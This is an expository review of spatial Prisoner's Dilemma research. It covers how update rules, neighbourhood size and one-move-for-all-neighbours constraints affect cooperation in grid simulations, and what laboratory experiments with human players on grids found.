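Fort and Viola's *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata* studies how much cooperation results when every cell uses win-stay, lose-shift and none copies a neighbour. Each cell plays one move against all its neighbours and adds up its scores. It keeps the move if the total is positive, changes it if the total is negative, and chooses at random if the total is zero. The payoffs are R = 1, P = −1, T = τ and S = −τ, with τ above 1. Some payoffs have to be negative because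 with Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0 no total could fall below zero, so the rule would never require a change.

With four neighbours, the result depends only on whether τ is above or below 3. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours scores 3 − τ, and a defector with one cooperating neighbour scores τ − 3. When τ rises past 3, the cooperator's score becomes negative and the defector's becomes positive, while no other total changes sign. The same reasoning gives thresholds of 5/3, 3 and 7 for eight neighbours.

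Fort and Viola ran each case from 100 random starts, mostly on grids of 100 by 100 cells. They compared the final share of cooperators with an estimate that ignores which cells are neighbors.

| Neighbours | Temptation τ | Cooperators on the grid | Estimate without clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 48.5% | 43.0% |
| 4 | above 3 | 28.0% | 34.2% |
| 8 | 1 to 5/3 | 56.3% | 46.1% |
| 8 | 5/3 to 3 | 43.6% | 42.0% |
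| 8 | 3 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.6% |
| 8 | above 7 | 32.0% | 33.4% |

Clustering helps cooperation when temptation is low and hurts it when temptation is high. With 12 neighbours and a temptation τ below 7/5, the share of cooperators reached about 80 per cent.

Two win-stay, lose-shift players would return to full cooperation within two rounds of a mistake, so a share near one half is low. Between two players, the victim responds by defecting too, which makes the defector's move unprofitable. On the grid, a mistake can persist because the victim's other neighbours make up for its loss. With four neighbours and τ = 2, a single accidental defector among cooperators scores 8 and keeps defecting. Each victim loses 2 points to the defector but gains 3 from its other neighbours, so its total is positive and it keeps cooperating. If τ is above 3, the victims do switch to defection, but that makes their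 own neighbours switch, and defection spreads outwards.

The clusters are thin and branching. With four neighbours and τ below 3, more than 80 per cent of the cells in a cluster lie on its edge. A cooperator needs three cooperating neighbours to stay satisfied and a defector only two, so defectors can form thinner chains, which sometimes connect across the whole grid. Clusters of defectors come in all sizes, and their number falls smoothly with size. This pattern vanished when Fort and Viola let the players update one after another, and with four neighbours the share of cooperators dropped to about 34 per cent below τ = 3 and 23 per cent above it.

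### Sixteen strategies in competition

Fort and Sicardi, in *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2×2 Spatial Games*, again let strategies compete. Each strategy was a list of four replies, each either C or D, and they scattered all 16 possible strategies at random over grids of 100 by 100 cells. Each player again made one move for all its neighbours. In one version, it treated the neighbourhood as a single opponent that had done whatever most of its members did. In the other, it counted the neighbourhood as cooperative with a probability equal to the share of neighbours who had cooperated. Players then copied the strategy of the highest scorer nearby. The payoffs were T = 1.333, R = 1, P = 0.5 and S = 0, and each result is an average over 100 random starts.

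With four neighbours, the majority version and no errors, several strategies coexisted, but fewer did as the error rate rose. When players made the wrong move 10 per cent of the time, either tit for tat or DDCD took over the entire grid, depending on the run. DDCD cooperates only after it has exploited a cooperative neighbourhood.

With eight neighbours, tit for tat was no longer among the winners. At error rates up to 1 per cent, the majority version ended with a mixture of DDCC and CDCC, and the version with chance ended with DDCC alone. When the error rate in the version with chance reached 25 per cent, CDCC took over completely.

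CDCC cooperates unless a neighbour, or here the neighbourhood, has just exploited it. Fort and Sicardi call it the "Non-Tempted Pavlov", because it behaves like win-stay, lose-shift but returns to cooperation after a successful defection. They identify it as the most robust winner across the settings and games they tried, including several besides the prisoner's dilemma. Between two players, it handles errors only moderately well. A single mistake sets off alternating retaliation, as in tit for tat. The next mistake always ends the retaliation in CDCC, but in tit for tat it leads to mutual defection half the time.

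The success of DDCC is harder to credit to either forgiveness or retaliation. DDCC defects after cooperating and cooperates after defecting, so it alternates regardless of what its neighbours do. Its success may owe more to each player making the same move against all its neighbours, and to the timing of the alternation among neighbours, than to how well it deals with another player.

The winners on the grid did poorly or moderately in a round robin. Fort and Sicardi calculated each strategy's score against all 16 in long games without errors. Friedman's unforgiving strategy came first with 14.83 points and always defect second with 14.66. Win-stay, lose-shift was fourth with 12.67, DDCC had 11.33, tit for tat had 10.17, and CDCC tied for tenth with 9.67. As with Nydegger's rule on Axelrod's grid, a strong average score against all the strategies did not predict which one would spread among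 neighbours.

Win-stay, lose-shift itself won none of the prisoner's dilemma runs. This seems to conflict with the results of Brauchli and colleagues, but the two models differ in several ways. Fort and Sicardi allowed only replies of C or D, apart from errors, while Brauchli and colleagues allowed any probability of cooperating and found the generous variants especially successful. The shared move probably matters too, because it prevents the quick recovery from errors that makes win-stay, lose-shift attractive between two players.

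### Longer memories

The number of strategies grows very quickly with memory. A player who remembers both moves of the last round can be in four situations and has 16 possible strategies. Remembering two rounds gives 16 situations and 65,536 strategies, and remembering three gives 64 situations and about 18 billion billion strategies. Grim's grid held one copy of each of his 121 strategies, but no grid could do that for every three-round strategy, so longer memories have to arise by mutation as the simulation runs.

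Lindgren and Nordahl (1994), in *Evolutionary dynamics of spatial games*, studied the iterated prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, with no upper limit on the space of strategies, and examined the effect of noise. Fort and Sicardi credit them with the first study to combine the two routes to cooperation, conditional strategies in repeated games and players who meet only their neighbours.

A longer memory lets a player distinguish an isolated defection from a run of them, which neither tit for tat nor win-stay, lose-shift can do. Tit for two tats made this distinction in Axelrod's second tournament, and TESTER exploited that strategy. On a grid, memory can also prolong a conflict after a player has changed strategy, as happened between Kirchkamp's players.

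## Who copies whom, and when: how far the results depend on the update rule

On both Axelrod's grid and Nowak and May's, players copy their highest-scoring neighbour, all at the same time. A modeller can change either rule without changing the game. When the cooperators are unconditional, such a change can determine whether cooperation survives.

### Updating one player at a time

The first objection concerned timing. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance argued that people, animals and atoms act at uncorrelated times, so a program that imitates them should let at most one player change in each small time step.

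Huberman and Glance reran one of Nowak and May's own cases, in which each player also plays against itself, on a grid of 99 by 99 cells with fixed edges and a single defector in the centre. When all players updated simultaneously, the same symmetrical mixture of cooperators and defectors appeared and was still there after 217 generations. When players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. Updating one at a time also led to universal defection from every other starting arrangement with at least one defector.

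Huberman and Glance do not give a value for the temptation b, but the pattern they reproduced arises when b is between 1.8 and 2. Any value in that range gives the same result, because a cooperator's score is a whole number from 1 to 9, a defector's is b times a whole number up to 8, and which of any two such scores is higher stays the same throughout the range.

The scores also explain the collapse. At b = 1.9, a cooperator on a straight border scores 6 and the defector opposite scores 5.7, so with simultaneous updating the whole front row of defectors switches and the border stays straight. If only one of them switches, the defectors on either side of it touch four cooperators instead of three and score 7.6, while the best cooperators next to them score 7. Those defectors go on defecting, and the cell that switched copies them at its next turn. A defector that juts out into cooperative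 territory keeps defecting, because it touches five cooperators and scores 9.5, more than any cooperator can. When cells update one at a time, cooperators can push a straight border forward only if 4b is less than 7, so b must be below 1.75.

Huberman and Glance also let players act on out-of-date scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived, even with one player updating at a time.

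### The reply

Nowak and May replied in 1994 with Sebastian Bonhoeffer. *More Spatial Games*, the longer of their two articles that year, compares deterministic with random copying, discrete with continuous time, and regular with random layouts. They argued that the benefit of space to cooperators is general, and found that cooperators could persist without all players updating at the same time if the temptation to defect was lower. The three continued the exchange in *Nature* with *Robustness of cooperation* (1996).

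A textbook chapter by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), *Robustness and fragility*, shows how both sides could be right. It starts with b = 1.85 on a grid of 81 by 81 cells, with 90 per cent cooperators, self-play and simultaneous imitation of the best, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | about 32% |
| Players update one after another | none |
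| Players choose at random 4% of the time | about 15% |
| Players choose at random 5% of the time | about 3% |
| No self-play | none, or a few small clusters |
| P = 0.1 instead of 0 | none, or a few small clusters |

Timing is thus only one of several small changes that destroy cooperation at this temptation. The chapter also cites a 1996 finding by Mukherji and colleagues that having about 15 per cent of the players out of step is enough to destroy it. At b = 1.3, however, with all the changes made at once, including the 5 per cent of random choices, more than half the players cooperated in the long run, up from 25 per cent at the start.

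Huberman and Glance showed that the ever-changing pattern, with its constant 0.318 share of cooperators, depends on all players updating at the same time. The reply showed that cooperators survive without simultaneous updating as long as the temptation to defect is moderate.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, later tested the timing of updates across games with R = 1, P = 0, T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. Timing rarely mattered. The one important exception was under imitate the best, in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. They place Huberman and Glance's case in that region; it has S = P = 0, so it lies on the border of the snowdrift games.

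### Four ways to copy

The choice of whom to copy matters more. In the table, πᵢ is a player's own score and πⱼ is a neighbour's score. The last two columns show the probability that a player with 5 points copies the neighbour it has picked when that neighbour has 6 points and 4 points, respectively.

| Rule | What the player does | Neighbour has 6 | Neighbour has 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the best | Adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among its neighbours and itself | certain, if nobody nearby has more | never |
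| Imitate if better | Picks a neighbour at random and copies it if πⱼ > πᵢ | certain | never |
| Proportional imitation | Picks a neighbour at random and, if πⱼ > πᵢ, copies it with probability (πⱼ − πᵢ)/Φ | 1 in 16 | never |
| Fermi rule | Picks a neighbour at random and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ))) | 73% | 27% |

Φ is large enough to keep the probability from exceeding 1. Roca and colleagues set it to k × [max(1, T) − min(0, S)] for players with k neighbours, which gives 16 with eight neighbours, T = 2 and S = 0. In the Fermi rule, named after a formula from physics, β sets how much scores count. The table uses β = 1. At β = 0 the player copies with probability 1/2, whatever the scores, and at β = 10 the rule is almost the same as imitate if better.

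Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May used a fifth rule, in which a player chooses whom to copy from among its neighbours and itself, with probability proportional to each one's score raised to a power m. With m = 1, a player quite often copies someone who did worse. As m grows, the rule approaches the imitate-the-best rule.

### One block of cooperators under two rules

Nine cooperators stand in a three-by-three square among defectors. Each player plays its eight neighbours but not itself, and the payoffs are T = 2, R = 1 and P = S = 0. The cooperator in the centre scores 8, the one in the middle of each side scores 5, and the one at each corner scores 3. A defector facing the middle of a side touches three cooperators and scores 6, more than any cooperator it touches.

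Under imitate the best, this defector converts nobody. All eight outer cooperators also touch the centre, which has 8 points, so they copy it and keep cooperating. The defectors do not change either, so the block stays as it is forever. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, derives that this happens for T between 5/3 and 8/3. Below 5/3 the block grows.

Under proportional imitation, a player compares itself with one random neighbour, so it may never compare itself with the centre. A corner cooperator scores 3 and touches two defectors with 6 points and two with 4. Its chance of defecting in a given round is 2/8 × 3/16 + 2/8 × 1/16, or 1 in 16. A cooperator in the middle of a side scores 5 and defects with probability 1/8 × 1/16, or 1 in 128. The block therefore loses an average of 9/32 of a member per round. It can also gain members from twelve defectors, eight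 that score 4 and touch a cooperator with 5, and four that score 2 and touch a cooperator with 3. Each joins with probability 1 in 128, so the average gain is 3/32 of a member per round, a third of the average loss.

Segovia-Martin simulated simultaneous imitation of the best on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with 1,000 random starts for each value of the temptation payoff T. Cooperators made up 43 per cent of the grid at T = 1.60, 21 per cent at 1.65 and about 0.02 per cent at 1.67. Above 5/3, cooperators survived only in solid rectangles at least three cells wide. Hauert had found that such blocks survived whether or not cells updated simultaneously, but that proportional imitation destroyed them.

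### Comparing the rules across many games

Hauert tested three update rules (imitate the best, proportional imitation, and the score-proportional rule with m = 1) on a 51 by 51 grid, with four and eight neighbours and with synchronous and asynchronous updating. Timing had surprisingly little effect. Randomness in copying had a much larger effect and moved the results towards those of a well-mixed population. Under the score-proportional rule, cooperators could hardly persist in the prisoner's dilemma. Hauert still concluded that space can promote cooperation in a small but important range of payoffs.

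Roca and colleagues found that in the prisoner's dilemma, the grid's benefit to cooperation "practically disappears" under every update rule except imitate the best. They simulated 10,000 players with four, six or eight neighbours, ran each game from 100 random starts, and compared every grid with a random network in which players had the same number of neighbours.

They also criticised Hauert's method. He ran each simulation for 48 generations, but they found that grids of that size need well over a thousand to settle. This is a serious fault for the random rules, which work slowly. They were less fair in claiming that Hauert thought his conclusions almost independent of the update rule. He said this only about timing, and he reported that the copying rule made a large difference.

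Their explanation compares a cooperator and a defector who each have k neighbours, of whom a share x cooperate. The cooperator scores k[x + (1 − x)S] and the defector kxT. In a prisoner's dilemma T is above 1 and S below 0, so the defector scores more however many of their neighbours cooperate. Cooperators can still outscore defectors under "imitate the best" because the rule is deterministic, so the borders between the two groups advance evenly and stay straight. Along a straight border, a cooperator has more cooperating neighbours than the defector opposite. Random copying makes borders ragged, which weakens this advantage.

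In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke let players update in random order and copy a neighbour with a probability that depends on the difference in scores. As the temptation to defect rose, the share of cooperators fell continuously from 100% to zero, so the two strategies coexisted over a range of temptation values.

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm repeated the comparison for one set of payoffs in another chapter, *Other types of neighborhoods and other decision rules*. About 90 per cent of players ended up cooperating under imitate the best, and none did under the other four rules. Under the score-proportional rule, cooperation began to appear only when m was above 5, where the rule is already close to imitate the best.

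Some randomness in the update rule can help cooperation. In *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009), each player follows proportional imitation with probability ρ and otherwise imitates the best, and some mixtures produce more cooperation than imitating the best alone. Cooperators also benefited in *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2012), where Liu, Chen and colleagues let only players dissatisfied with their score try to copy a neighbour.

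The order of events within a single update also matters. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a mixture of the two orders that Ohtsuki and Nowak compared. Each update is gap-filling (death first) with probability δ and pushing out (birth first) otherwise. The paper cites an earlier proof by Zukewich and colleagues that, for memoryless players with k neighbours each, selection favours cooperation exactly when b/c is above k/δ, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the partner. With four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost when δ is 1 and more than eight times when δ is one half, while no benefit is large enough when δ is 0.

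### How many neighbours

Hauert derived the payoffs at which a small cluster of cooperators can grow under imitate the best, with R = 1 and P = 0. The condition is T < 2 + 2S with four neighbours and T < S + 5/3 with eight. If an exploited cooperator does no worse than a mutual defector (S = 0), four neighbours are better for cooperation, because the cluster can grow at temptations up to 2 instead of 1.67. The two limits are equal at S = −1/3, and below that eight neighbours are better. Axelrod's payoffs, rescaled to T = 2 and S = −0.5, fail both conditions, which at that S require T below 1 with four neighbours and below 1.17 with eight.

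Larger neighbourhoods eventually remove the benefit. In the example with 90 per cent cooperation, Izquierdo and colleagues widened the area in which players both play and copy. The results below are for the "imitate the best" rule.

| Neighbours | Shape | Cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | von Neumann, one step | about 75% |
| 8 | Moore, one step | about 90% |
| 12 | von Neumann, two steps | usually over 90% |
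| 24 | von Neumann, three steps, or Moore, two steps | none |

Roca and colleagues found that the number of neighbours each player has matters less than whether those neighbours are also neighbours of each other. On a grid where each player has four neighbours, no two of them are next to each other, and cooperation was much the same as on a random network. With eight neighbours, 43 per cent of the possible pairs among them are next to each other, and the grid made a real difference to cooperation. On that grid, a player who copies a cooperator is also next to some of that cooperator's partners.

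### Players who can retaliate

Nearly all this work concerns players who always cooperate or always defect. The game is different when players choose between tit for tat and always defect. Under Axelrod's payoffs, whenever w is above 1/2, each of these strategies is the better reply to itself, and both players do best if both play tit for tat. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

In stag hunts, Roca and colleagues found that the grid promoted cooperation under every rule they tried, although the effect was small when copying was very random. In a well-mixed population, cooperators need a minimum share to spread. On a grid, they exceed that share in some places by chance and expand from there. How much the grid helps reciprocators should therefore depend much less on the copying rule than how much it helps unconditional cooperators. This is an inference, because Roca and colleagues simulated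 single games, and it covers only these two strategies.

Reciprocators still gain an advantage from spatial structure when players imitate the best. With eight neighbours, a straight border of tit for tat players advances into defectors whenever w is above 1/3, the value at which both sides score 24 points. The threshold in a well-mixed population is 1/2. The details of replacement can also shift such thresholds, as the two versions of the line of 500 players showed.

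Retaliation also helps in direct simulations with random copying. In *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) simulated tit for tat, always cooperate and always defect on a square grid with four neighbours and on random networks. Players copied a neighbour with some noise, and tit-for-tat players had a fixed amount deducted from their payoff for inspecting their partners. As long as this deduction was reasonable, tit for tat kept cooperators from dying out on both kinds of network, at every temptation that makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Among memoryless players under similar copying, cooperation dies out once the temptation is high enough.

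Szabó, Antal and colleagues, in *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, used the same three strategies with random one-at-a-time updating and the imitate-if-better rule. They also forced every player to cooperate with a fixed probability, and found that this did not always have the desired effect. In a follow-up, *On the Role of External Constraints in a Spatially Extended Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tit for tat defects against defectors and cooperates with everyone else. This ignores the opening moves, which is reasonable only if players change strategy rarely compared with how often they play.

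Newer grid studies have often dropped both early conventions, simultaneous updating and the imitate-the-best rule. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) has four competing strategies and *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) has eight, on a grid of 200 by 200 cells. In both, one random player at a time compares itself with one of its four neighbours under a Fermi rule in which scores count heavily.

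For strategies with longer memory, the evidence on timing comes mostly from populations without a grid. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) first has all players update together, then repeats the test with one player updating at a time, for strategies that remember two rounds. In the second version, evolution still resolved almost all the games with 1,000 players, but some remained unresolved with 100. Each player's score in this version is a running average that includes earlier games, so players act partly on old information, as in Huberman and Glance's runs with delayed scores.

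The timing of moves is separate from the timing of strategy updates. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) compares repeated games with and without simultaneous moves, and finds that cooperation tends to be lower when partners move at different times, with some exceptions.

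## What people do when they play on a grid

Unconditional cooperators do well on a grid mainly when players copy their highest-scoring neighbor. To test whether people do this, researchers have assigned volunteers to cells on a virtual grid and paid them according to their scores.

### Testing the copying rule

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16 for *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010). In 15 groups, each student kept the same four neighbours on a four-by-four grid with wrapped edges for 25 rounds. In the ten control groups, the computer moved everyone to a random new cell before every round, so no cluster could last. Each round, students chose a single move to play against all four neighbours. The payoffs were 40 cents for T, 30 for R, 10 for P and 0 for S. After each round, students saw their neighbours' moves and earnings,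 so they could have copied the highest earner.

Keeping the same neighbours made no significant difference to how much people cooperated. Cooperation began at 70 per cent on the fixed grids and 71 per cent in the reshuffled groups, then declined in both, and stable clusters of cooperators never formed.

At first, 62 per cent of choices matched the rule "imitate the best". With only two possible moves, however, a player who chooses at random matches any rule half the time. If the 38 per cent of choices that broke the rule were made at random, about 76 per cent of all choices were random. The share that broke the rule fell by about 4 per cent each round, to roughly 15 per cent by the end, which would mean that about 30 per cent of choices were still random. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who chose at random this often and otherwise imitated the best, cooperation declined as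 it had among the students, with or without fixed neighbours.

"Random" here covers any choice that copying cannot explain, including deliberate experiments. Students often changed their move even when no neighbour had played differently. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time, and cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28 per cent of the time, although there were only 45 cases of the latter. In the textbook simulations described earlier, cooperation almost died out when the temptation to defect was high and players chose at random only 5 per cent of the time.

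### Moody conditional cooperation

Sixteen players may be too few for clusters to form. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 students on a 13 by 13 grid, where each student chose one move per round to play against all eight neighbours. The payoffs, similar to Nowak and May's, were 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator, 7 cents for mutual cooperation, and nothing for meeting a defector. The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with new neighbours every round, and 58 more with fixed neighbours.

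Cooperation started above 50 per cent in the first part and fell for about 25 rounds. In the reshuffled part it stayed near 20 per cent. It rose to 32 per cent at the start of the third part, when neighbours were fixed again, and soon fell back. Once cooperation settled, its level was about the same with and without fixed neighbours.

Computer players who copied their most successful neighbour on the same grid ended with almost everyone or nobody cooperating, depending on how they started, and never settled near 20 per cent cooperation. More than 70 per cent of the students' moves agreed with this rule, but Grujić and colleagues showed that this could be coincidence. They kept each student's sequence of moves, assigned the students to random cells a thousand times, and found about as much apparent imitation. In the questionnaire afterwards, no student claimed to have copied the most successful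 neighbour.

The students' choices depended on both their neighbours' previous moves and their own. A student who had just cooperated was more likely to cooperate again the more neighbours had cooperated, and in the third part the chance was above one half when at least three had. A student who had just defected rarely cooperated, and was slightly less likely to do so when more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation, where the mood is the player's own last move.

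In the third part, 91 of the 169 students fitted this description. Another 69 always or mostly defected, and nine always or mostly cooperated. All the types earned similar amounts on average, so the students had little reason to change.

Moody conditional cooperation and imitate the best lead to different results at the edge of a cluster of cooperators. With these payoffs, a cooperator on a straight border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 35 cents, while the defector opposite has three and earns 30. Under imitate the best, the cooperator keeps cooperating, the defector switches, and the cluster grows. A moody player in the defector's place has just defected, so it probably defects again, whatever its neighbours earned. A moody player in the cooperator's place is more likely than not to cooperate again, but it may defect. The cluster therefore loses members at its edge and seldom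 gains new ones.

*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports the same asymmetry in three experiments with fixed networks. Cooperators with more defecting neighbours were more likely to start defecting, but defectors with more cooperating neighbours were no more likely to start cooperating.

### More than a thousand players

If people ignore their neighbours' earnings, the shape of the network should matter little. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) made this prediction from a model with cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. Four of the researchers behind it then helped to test the prediction on 1,229 secondary-school students in Aragón, Spain, as Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) describe in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

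One experiment put 625 students on a 25 by 25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network where students had from two to 16 neighbours. Earlier simulations had suggested that uneven networks would especially favour cooperation. The payoffs had the same 10, 7, 0, 0 pattern, and everyone again chose one move for all their neighbours. The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and 59 with reshuffled ones.

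Cooperation fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent on both networks, following almost identical curves. It was low from the start in the reshuffled rounds. Students again behaved like moody conditional cooperators, and their neighbours' earnings did not predict their next move.

*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, by Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, reanalysed data from three experiments on grids. It found no significant evidence for imitate the best, or for rules in which a player compares itself with one neighbour, but all three experiments supported moody conditional cooperation. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compares learning processes that might produce this behaviour. It reports that only reinforcement learning, in which people repeat moves that have worked well for them, makes moody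 conditional cooperation evolutionarily stable.

### When fixed neighbours do help

The grid models predict that a network helps cooperation only at some payoffs. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argue that most earlier experiments used payoffs at which theory predicts cooperation will fail. They took their condition from the gap-filling model described earlier, where selection favours memoryless cooperators when b/c is greater than the number of neighbours, k. When this holds, the benefit b from a single cooperating neighbour exceeds kc, the total cost of cooperating.

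In one experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds on small rings, with one neighbour on each side and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when the computer reshuffled the ring every round. In a second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds on rings with two, four or six neighbours and a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. With fixed neighbours, cooperation stabilised when b/c was greater than the number of neighbours and kept falling when it was equal or lower. Cooperation also fell when b/c was greater than the number of neighbours but the computer reshuffled the players.

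Cooperators formed clusters only in games where the condition held, and in those games defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. People also experimented less. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators defected in the next round 5 per cent of the time in these games, compared with 14 per cent in the other games and 28 per cent among Traulsen's students.

This is the best laboratory evidence for the clustering mechanism, but it does not rule out retaliation as an explanation. Reshuffling breaks up clusters, but it also prevents players from responding to a neighbour's last move. Rand and colleagues reply that earlier experiments with fixed neighbours also allowed retaliation, and cooperation still collapsed. Retaliation may still work better in the games where they found lasting cooperation, because a player with only two neighbours who defects to punish one of them harms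 fewer bystanders.

For payoffs that do not reduce to a single benefit and cost, the equivalent of b/c is

(T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S).

Axelrod's payoffs give 7/3, so cooperation should succeed with two neighbours but not with four or eight.

### Results that do not fit

The 10, 7, 0, 0 payoffs give a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5.67. Each of the 169 students in Madrid had eight neighbours, more than this ratio, but players on the grid in Aragón had only four, and cooperation fell there anyway. To explain the Aragón result, Rand and colleagues point out that the experiment had only one grid and one uneven network, and speculate that secondary-school students may experiment more than older players.

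Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, deliberately tested the condition. They had 144 people play for 50 rounds on four-by-four grids, with T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. The benefit-to-cost ratio was 5 and each player had four neighbours, but cooperation still fell from about 50 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

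| Experiment (one move for all neighbours) | Players | Neighbours | Ratio | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 400 | 4 | 3 | declined, as in the control |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | about 30% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 144 | 4 | 5 | 30–40% |
| Rand and colleagues, students | 109 | 2 | 6 | high and stable |

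Experimentation may explain part of the conflict. Rand and colleagues calculated that if players switch at random 5.1 per cent of the time, the b/c ratio needed with four neighbours rises from 4 to 4.99. A ratio of 5 barely exceeds that, and slightly more experimentation would make it too low. By the same reasoning, 5.67 might also have been too low for the students in Aragón. The rule b/c > k therefore gives a minimum, and when people experiment, the ratio often has to be higher.

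In Grujić and Lenaerts's experiment, five of the nine groups saw their neighbours' earnings and four saw only their moves. People who saw earnings tended to copy more successful neighbours, which is closer to the grid models, and they did so more when the difference in earnings was larger. Overall cooperation was similar in the two conditions, though a more detailed analysis found it slightly lower when people could see earnings. Since defectors usually earned more, imitation mostly led people to defect.

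### One move for all neighbours

In all these experiments, each person chose a single move for the whole neighbourhood. The researchers copied this rule from the grid models, where a player is either a cooperator or a defector. This rule makes tit for tat impossible, because a player cannot respond to one neighbour without making the same move against the others.

Suppose a player in Aragón had three cooperating neighbours and one defector. If the player defected in response, the defector would lose 10 points and each cooperator would lose 7, so the cooperators would bear 21 of the 31 points lost. Each cooperator would see an unprovoked defection and might defect in return. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports that when simulated players use plain tit for tat with one move for all neighbours, the network ends in full cooperation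 or full defection within a few rounds.

Experiments without a grid point to the same difficulty. Grujić, Eke and Cabrales had people play repeatedly in groups of two to five. In pairs, cooperation fell at first and then rose above 80 per cent, but larger groups cooperated less. Martinez Martinez and Normann also found less cooperation in larger groups, even though they kept the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection and a single deviation the same for every group size.

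### A separate move for each neighbour

For *The Concomitance of Prosociality and Social Networking Agency* (2023), Jia, Romić and colleagues put 735 students from Chinese universities on seven-by-seven grids, where each played four neighbours for 50 rounds. The payoffs were T = 6, R = 4, P = 0 and S = −2. "Constrained" players had to make the same move against all four neighbours, while "free" players could choose a separate move for each. The researchers compared populations in which none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the players were free.

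Cooperation rose steadily with the share of free players. Kobe University's (2025) announcement of the published version gives a rate of 14 per cent when everyone was constrained and over 80 per cent when everyone was free. Free players cooperated on 73 per cent of their moves in the first round, before they could learn anything from their neighbours, so many probably expected reciprocity to work. Most constrained players defected in most of their interactions. When everyone was free, the largest group were conditional cooperators, who typically played tit for tat.

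Cooperating in this game costs a player 2 and gives the neighbour 6, so b/c is 3. Each player has four neighbours, so by the rule b/c > k cooperation should have failed. It did when players had to make the same move against all their neighbours, but it succeeded when they could choose a separate move for each, on the same grid and with the same payoffs. Kirchkamp's simulations, in which players could also treat each neighbour differently, had suggested the same effect.

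Jia and colleagues reproduced their results with a model in which players respond to their neighbours' previous moves and never copy anyone's strategy. Retaliation is therefore a more likely cause of the high cooperation than clustering. The experiment had no reshuffled control, so it cannot show whether the grid had any effect beyond keeping the same pairs together. Free players cooperated at about the same rate as players in the two-person games of Grujić, Eke and Cabrales, which had no grid.
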